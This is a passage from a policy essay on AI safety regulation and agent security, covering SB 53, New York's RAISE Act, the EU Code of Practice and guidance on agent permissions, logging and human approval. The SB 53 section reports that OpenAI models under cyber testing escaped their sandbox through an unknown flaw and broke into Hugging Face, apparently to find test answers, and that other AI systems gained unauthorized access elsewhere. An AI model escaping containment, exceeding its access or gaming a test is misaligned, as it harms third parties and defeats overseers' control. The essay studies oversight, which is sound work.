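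Companies also did badly on some fairly specific promises. Eight scored zero on bug bounties for AI flaws, even though a bounty is easy to check and companies have good reason to advertise one, since people can't take part in a program they haven't heard of. Salesforce claimed credit for its program but didn't specify that it covered AI systems. The zeros for protecting model weights are harder to interpret, because a company may not want to describe its defenses to potential thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

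So the study shows that vague commitments are harder to check, but not that companies kept them less often. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%. If each had randomly awarded points in about half the cases, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. Corrected for chance on the scale that Stevens and colleagues used for security standards, the researchers' agreement is roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for the readers in that earlier study. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published. This is better evidence that open wording divides assessors than the four disputed passages in the tax agency's standard.

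The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. The companies that signed first scored higher (69%, against 45% for the second group), but they may have been doing more before they signed.

### A late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The scores also stop at the end of 2024, and a company that has reported on one model may not report on the next. Google got credit in the study for publishing safety evaluations. But in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published the card about three weeks later.

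Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics answered that the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

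Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. If an experimental version doesn't count, a company can give a model to millions of people indefinitely without having to publish a report. Google published its report after a short delay, so this is a fairly mild case. But the promise was voluntary, and nobody had the power to decide who was right.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California has since made some of these promises legally binding. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to do the following:

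1. It publishes a framework on its website that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
2. It follows the framework. It can change the text, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.
3. It publishes a report with each new frontier model, which includes whether it used outside evaluators.
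4. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, as the office explains on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.
5. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025).

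The law also bans misleading statements about compliance and protects some whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

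### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards for a model at that level against behavior such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

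*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

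OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it wrote the text and could have settled the question before it had a product to release, as the Midas Project also pointed out. The reading also gives more weight to long-range autonomy, which nobody can measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for it and relies on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

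### A break-in that California didn't require anyone to report

A more serious incident followed that summer, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

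OpenAI told the public about the incident, but SB 53 didn't require it to tell the state. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED explains that the reporting requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

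The legislature had limited the reporting duty fairly clearly, and the break-in fell outside it. Vague wording had little to do with this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that, before passing the bill, lawmakers had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. A looser duty to report any "serious loss of control" might well have covered the break-in, but it would also have let a company argue that a particular escape wasn't serious.

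The state has other powers, and its attorney general opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

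Outsiders have learned a good deal about the incident, but on OpenAI's terms. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded, which a regulator would presumably want to know. Mission Local reports that incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, also fell outside SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

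### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers might not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in to New York either.

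New York is still setting up enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four broad duties: to evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

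The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington research center. The information on New York's fines comes from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
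| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Optional, but the company discloses whether it used them | Optional, but the company discloses whether it used them | Required by the Code, with two exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
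| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some employees | None in the Act | Yes, under a separate EU law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code has the strictest requirements of the three for outside evaluation and incident reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a category that fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than anything in the state laws. But a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified experts. Both exceptions are reasonable, since good evaluators are scarce, but the company itself initially decides whether its model is similar enough and whether it has looked hard enough for experts.

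### Whether binding a company to its own text rewards vague text

A company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to put less in it. If it promises to test its models every three months, it is in violation as soon as it misses a date, whereas a promise to test them "regularly" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 lists topics that a framework has to cover, but a company can deal with many of them in one general sentence. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with communicating honestly about it and not violating it.

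Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes a useful test for any AI rule, which is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53's 15-day deadline passes this test, but its requirement that a company follow its framework mostly fails because the company wrote the framework. Edelman described how courts gradually came to interpret civil rights law through employers' own procedures. California's legislature gave companies a similar role in defining their obligations, but did so deliberately and all at once.

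Some companies have moved in the direction this argument predicts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED. But competition could explain this just as well, and xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. A fairer test would compare revisions since January 2026 at companies just above the $500 million threshold with revisions at companies just below it, although there may be too few of either.

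Supporters of the law reply that it discourages empty promises in other ways. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules. They say governments should instead let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to verify it. The report lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make, so the state could later require more detail. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

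Publication seems to be the strongest part of this reply. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI within days of a release because the framework and the safety report were both public, and a company that weakens its framework now has to explain why. But the case also supports the other side, because OpenAI's main defense was that its framework was unclear. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could make that defense more attractive, since an unclear sentence has more than one reasonable reading. However, the exception covers only false statements, so it wouldn't excuse a company for failing to follow its framework.

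The law's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. CalMatters describes it as covering employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had skipped a test might not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow scope to late amendments. The law still protects some of the people most likely to know whether a company had followed its framework.

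The reports that companies must file go to the state, and the public sees little of them. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish an anonymized summary once a year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One advantage of this secrecy is that companies may be more frank, since the SEC used SolarWinds' internal scorecards against it. But customers and rivals can't compare a company's incidents with its promises, which leaves that check entirely to a small state office.

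ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the attorney general to rely on news reports, tips and suspicion. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. If a two-week delay would cost the company $19 million in sales, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to wait, even if it were certain to be caught. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and the company would probably worry more about the time and reputation it would lose in an investigation.

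### A precedent from hiring

New York City has already tried letting companies decide whether a disclosure law applies to them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool when, for example, its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters also look at résumés can decide that its tool isn't covered, and doesn't have to disclose that decision.

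For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Nobody can tell from those numbers how many employers broke the law. If all 391 used tools the law covers, about 95% failed to post a required audit. If only the 18 that posted audits used such tools, every employer that had to post one complied. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, used a tool the law doesn't cover or used no tool at all.

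Nearly all the audits that employers did post showed an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or stopped using it, and the public would never have seen the audit.

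The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. Relying on complaints works badly here because rejected applicants usually don't know that software was involved.

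The frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem because computing power and revenue are much easier to determine than whether a score "substantially" assisted a decision, and the largest developers are already well known. But incident reporting has the same weakness, since the company is usually the first to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. If it decides that the event wasn't, the state receives no report. As in New York, an absence of reports could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported what did.

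### Who may act as evaluator

Outside checks on AI companies are still rare and mostly voluntary. According to CSIS's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large international group of experts, warns that skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards and that it is uncertain how well many protections work in practice. Only three of the seven companies in a 2025 Future of Life Institute review reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, and those reports are the companies' own accounts of their testing.

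California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement. New York legislators dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Under that law, the evaluators must report noncompliance and can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that such penalties could deter the independent researchers who do much of this work.

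California has meanwhile started to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The other requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

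A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would regulate evaluators more loosely. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

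There is a reasonable case for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, many of them work at small nonprofits, and a slow or expensive licensing process could leave the field to a few large audit firms. Without a license requirement, though, a company could hire a friendly consultant with no relevant experience and truthfully announce an independent evaluation. A registry would exclude the worst of these consultants, but companies on the PCI council's list of approved scanners still certified a shop with many security flaws. The trial in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluator matters more than whether the evaluator is licensed or registered. The Illinois law appears to expect developers to find their own evaluators, so developers will presumably both choose and pay them.

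## Guidance on securing AI agents

Laws such as SB 53 apply to the few companies that build the most capable models. Far more organizations use AI agents for work such as answering customers, issuing refunds or changing software, and most of the security advice for these organizations is voluntary. Common recommendations are to give an agent only the access its task needs (least privilege), have a person approve its most consequential actions, and log what it does.

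### Who has written guidance so far

The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. It recommends more than 100 practices, with little indication of which matter most.

The agencies set one strict-sounding limit on scope by saying that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But they don't define low risk, and they are writing partly for defense and critical infrastructure, where they note that agents already support mission-critical work. One hospital could cite this limit to let an agent book appointments, because booking involves no treatment, while another could cite it to refuse, because an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals a diagnosis.

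In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released a list of the ten most serious risks for agents, which it describes as the work of more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The list sets no requirements, so a company can respond to "identity and privilege abuse" by reviewing its agents' access once a year or by issuing credentials that expire after every job. This difference will matter more if people start using the list to certify companies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced an "Adoption Challenge" that offers participants recognition and certification, and whoever awards the certificates will have to decide which response is good enough.

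OWASP's advice for programmers is more concrete. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP guide, includes sample code for many of the controls. The table compares the cheat sheet with the agencies' guidance on the five choices a standard can leave open.

| Choice | Joint guidance from the cyber agencies | OWASP's cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, as the organization judges them | Whatever agents the organization builds |
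| Threshold | The organization decides what is high-impact, with three examples | Four sample risk levels and an adjustable cut-off |
| Control | More than 100 recommended practices | Sample code for the main controls |
| Proof | Logs, tests and audits of the organization's own design | Logs and audit trails |
| Assessor | Outside reviews of some systems, with no set qualifications | None named |

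Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) since the government launched it in January 2026. The launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework's measures as recommendations. Organizations choose suitable uses for agents, limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" that need human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. So the organization again sets the scope and the main threshold.

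NIST may eventually produce more exact guidance. It is working on control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as "fully-specified sets" of controls and supporting guidance. The overlays draw on NIST's 800-53 catalogue, where many controls contain blanks, such as how often to review user accounts. An overlay can fill in those blanks for a particular kind of system.

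NIST plans one control overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. It had posted neither when it last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026. It had posted a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that make forecasts and doesn't address agents. The October update renamed the project because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

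NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to work on how agents identify themselves, operate together and stay secure (SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury thinks it could lead to guidance that influences what buyers demand of vendors and perhaps what regulators expect. The guidance would then have some force even though it is voluntary, much as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework does because of Ohio's data-breach defense.

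### Least privilege depends on how a company describes the task

The cheat sheet contrasts two ways to give an agent access to a computer. In the first, the agent can run any command. In the second, it can only read files, and only those in a folder of reports whose names don't suggest they contain passwords or keys. An outsider could check the second arrangement in a few minutes by asking the agent to open a file in another folder.

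The joint guidance also makes fairly exact recommendations about access, all of which an assessor could test. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its actions don't appear under someone else's name. The system should check permission at every request, not just when the agent starts. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

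The guidance can't specify what each agent's task is. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. If the company describes the task as answering that person's questions, the access is clearly excessive. If it describes the task as finding times when the entire staff is free, the assistant may need everybody's calendars, though perhaps not the titles of their meetings. A company that describes its agents' tasks broadly can therefore give them broad access and truthfully say that it follows least privilege.

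OWASP adds a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Two agents might both have access to a refund system, but one prepares refunds for an employee to send and the other sends them itself. Least privilege alone may not distinguish them. But "minimum autonomy" has the same weakness as "minimum access", because both depend on what the company wants the agent to do.

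### Logs that nobody could read

In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on the OWASP list, Sotiropoulos (2026) recommends that organizations "log everything with provenance", meaning they should also record where each piece of information came from. The joint guidance calls for comprehensive logs that include prompts, tool use, decisions and the agent's internal reasoning. The cheat sheet's sample code records less. For each tool use, it logs the settings (with passwords and similar details removed), whether the action succeeded and how long it took.

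After an agent deletes a customer's record, an investigator might be able to work out why from the first kind of log, but the second would show only which tool the agent used and that the deletion succeeded. Both companies could say that they log their agents' actions. The second company also has a defensible reason for keeping less, because a log full of customers' messages could itself be stolen.

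Neither document has a fixed period for keeping logs, as the electric grid standard did, or a deadline for reading them.

Reading the logs is the harder problem. The cheat sheet's sample code raises an alert if an agent uses tools more than 30 times a minute. An agent that stayed at that limit for eight hours would produce 14,400 entries, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need 40 hours to read them. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are large, repetitive and poorly structured, and recommend combining automated analysis with human review. They don't specify how much a person should review, so a company could comply by using a program that flags almost nothing and having an employee read whatever it flags.

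Some of the advice on logs is easier to check. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to write to the logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

### What counts as high-impact

The documents differ slightly in how they describe the actions that need approval. The joint guidance covers "high impact" actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The cheat sheet covers "high-impact or irreversible" actions. In July, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". When an agent looks up a patient's HIV test, the action is sensitive, but the company may not consider it high-impact or irreversible, so only the July wording clearly covers it.

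The agencies specify that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the organization to choose the cut-offs.

The cheat sheet's sample code rates reading a file as low risk, writing one as medium, sending an email as high and transferring money as critical. By default, the code is supposed to approve only low-risk actions automatically. A company can raise that cut-off by changing one setting, and it may need to change the ratings too, because reading a file is harmless if it holds a library's catalogue but not if it holds a clinic's patient records.

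The code also mistakenly compares the risk levels as words, which ranks them alphabetically as critical, high, low, medium. With the default setting, the program would automatically approve money transfers and other critical actions and send only medium-risk actions to a person. Replacing the words with numbers from 1 to 4 would fix this, and OWASP may have corrected its own version. But a company that copied the code could report in good faith that a person approves every critical action, and an auditor who read the policy and saw the approval program would probably agree, even though a single test transfer would reveal the problem.

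### Three firms with the same approval rule

Approval software that works correctly can still provide very different amounts of review. In this invented example, three online shops use agents to handle refunds and customer accounts, and each requires human approval for "high-impact" actions. Each shop's agents take 1,000 actions in a week, 10 of which are serious mistakes.

Firm A counts only refunds above $5,000 as high-impact. Firm B also counts smaller refunds, account closures and changes to customers' bank details. Firm C sends every action to an employee, who has six seconds to review each one. The chances of noticing a mistake are guesses.

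| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to a reviewer | 5 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Time for each action | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Total review time | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Serious mistakes among the actions sent | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Chance that the reviewer notices a mistake | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Mistakes stopped, on average | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1 |

All three firms comply with a rule that requires approval for high-impact actions and lets the operator decide which actions qualify. Firm C has the most impressive policy, since a person approves everything its agents do, but it stops the fewest mistakes and spends twice as much time on review as Firm A. To match Firm B, Firm C's reviewer would have to notice 64% of the mistakes while spending six seconds on each action. Reviewing every action for five minutes would take about 83 hours a week, which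 is roughly the work of two full-time employees.

A firm that reviews few actions can still be safe. If Firm A's agents could not close accounts or change bank details, the firm would have less to review and might be the safest of the three. An assessor therefore has to look at access and approval together.

The rejection rate doesn't show whether human review works either. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be inattentive, or the agent may be good at its job. A better test is to put known mistakes into the queue, without carrying them out, and count how many the reviewer stops. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would work even if the firms never agreed on what "high-impact" means. The agencies recommend regularly assessing whether human review and other safeguards remain effective, but they don't specify a method or a passing score.

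### What is known about practice

Limited evidence suggests that approval becomes routine. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in more than 40%. Anthropic has also reported that users approve about 93% of the agent's permission requests.

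These figures fit approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests in a row stop examining them, but they don't establish it. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when it went wrong. That could be a better use of their attention. The data come from one company's product, mostly used for programming, and don't include how many harmful actions people approved.

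According to Fintech News Singapore, Singapore's regulator IMDA also warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has been reliable. Approving actions carefully is therefore hardest when the agent is most reliable. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions, a reviewer who checks 50 actions a day will see one about every 200 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

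Outsiders also know little about how developers test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. The developers of 25 of them had disclosed no internal safety test results. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. As with the frontier safety frameworks, a developer may have done tests that it didn't publish. The index covers the companies that make agents, but their customers can still give a well-tested agent far too much access.

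The incident records are more useful for identifying problems than solutions. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of incidents for the newest edition of its separate list of risks for language model applications. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that the experts' ranking and the incident data agreed most clearly on "Excessive Agency", now third on the list. Zenity is a sponsor and has an interest in selling protection for agents, but the finding supports the emphasis on limiting what agents can do. It doesn't show whether companies that follow the guidance have fewer incidents.

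The joint guidance contains no outcome data of its own, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar organizations that do and don't follow any of these documents. The guidance was only seven months old in December 2026, which left little time for such a comparison. For now, the case for these controls rests on reasoning and on experience with older systems. These support limiting access reasonably well, because it has the same purpose whether the user is a person or a program, but they are weaker support for human approval, because an agent can produce requests much faster than a colleague can.

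### Why the guidance might have to stay open for now

The agencies give technical reasons for their caution about exact rules. They consider the relevant standards immature and warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent security tests. In their view, these limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If so, companies could end up reporting a required test score that is weak evidence of safety.

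A fixed approval threshold would have its own problems. A rule that people must review at least 5% of actions would make Firm A review more, but Firm C would satisfy it, and the rule would be pointless for an agent that only searches a public catalogue. Fixed lists of actions also go out of date, because agents gain new tools that a list written for email and payments may not mention.

The agencies instead recommend starting agents with little autonomy and expanding it as evidence accumulates. They don't specify how much evidence is enough, but statistics can help. If an agent completes n similar actions without a serious mistake, the rough 95% confidence upper limit on its true error rate is 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean actions, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean actions. The estimate assumes that somebody would have noticed a mistake,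 and that the agent and its work stay the same. A new model or tool can make the earlier record a poor guide, which is a reason not to write "3,000 actions" into a standard.

Companies are already using agents while they wait for guidance. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025 and still had no agent overlay 14 months later. That is slow compared with the pace of the technology, though not by the historical standards Choi describes. In the meantime, each company had to settle the open choices for itself, and many probably accepted their software's defaults.

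Coglianese and Lazer's advice to treat each component of a problem separately suggests a compromise. Some of the agencies' recommendations barely depend on how capable agents become. An agent should have its own identity, and it shouldn't be able to change its privileges, edit its logs, or decide when it needs approval. A standard could require these measures now and have an assessor test them, much as Cyber Essentials does with a few named controls for ordinary computers.

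A standard could leave "high-impact" undefined for longer and still require companies to disclose how they define it. A customer of the three shops would learn a lot from the list of actions that need approval, the share of actions sent to a reviewer, the usual time spent on each review, and the results of the latest test with planted mistakes. Companies could disclose all of this before anyone agrees on the right threshold, and Firm C would have to publish its review time of six seconds.
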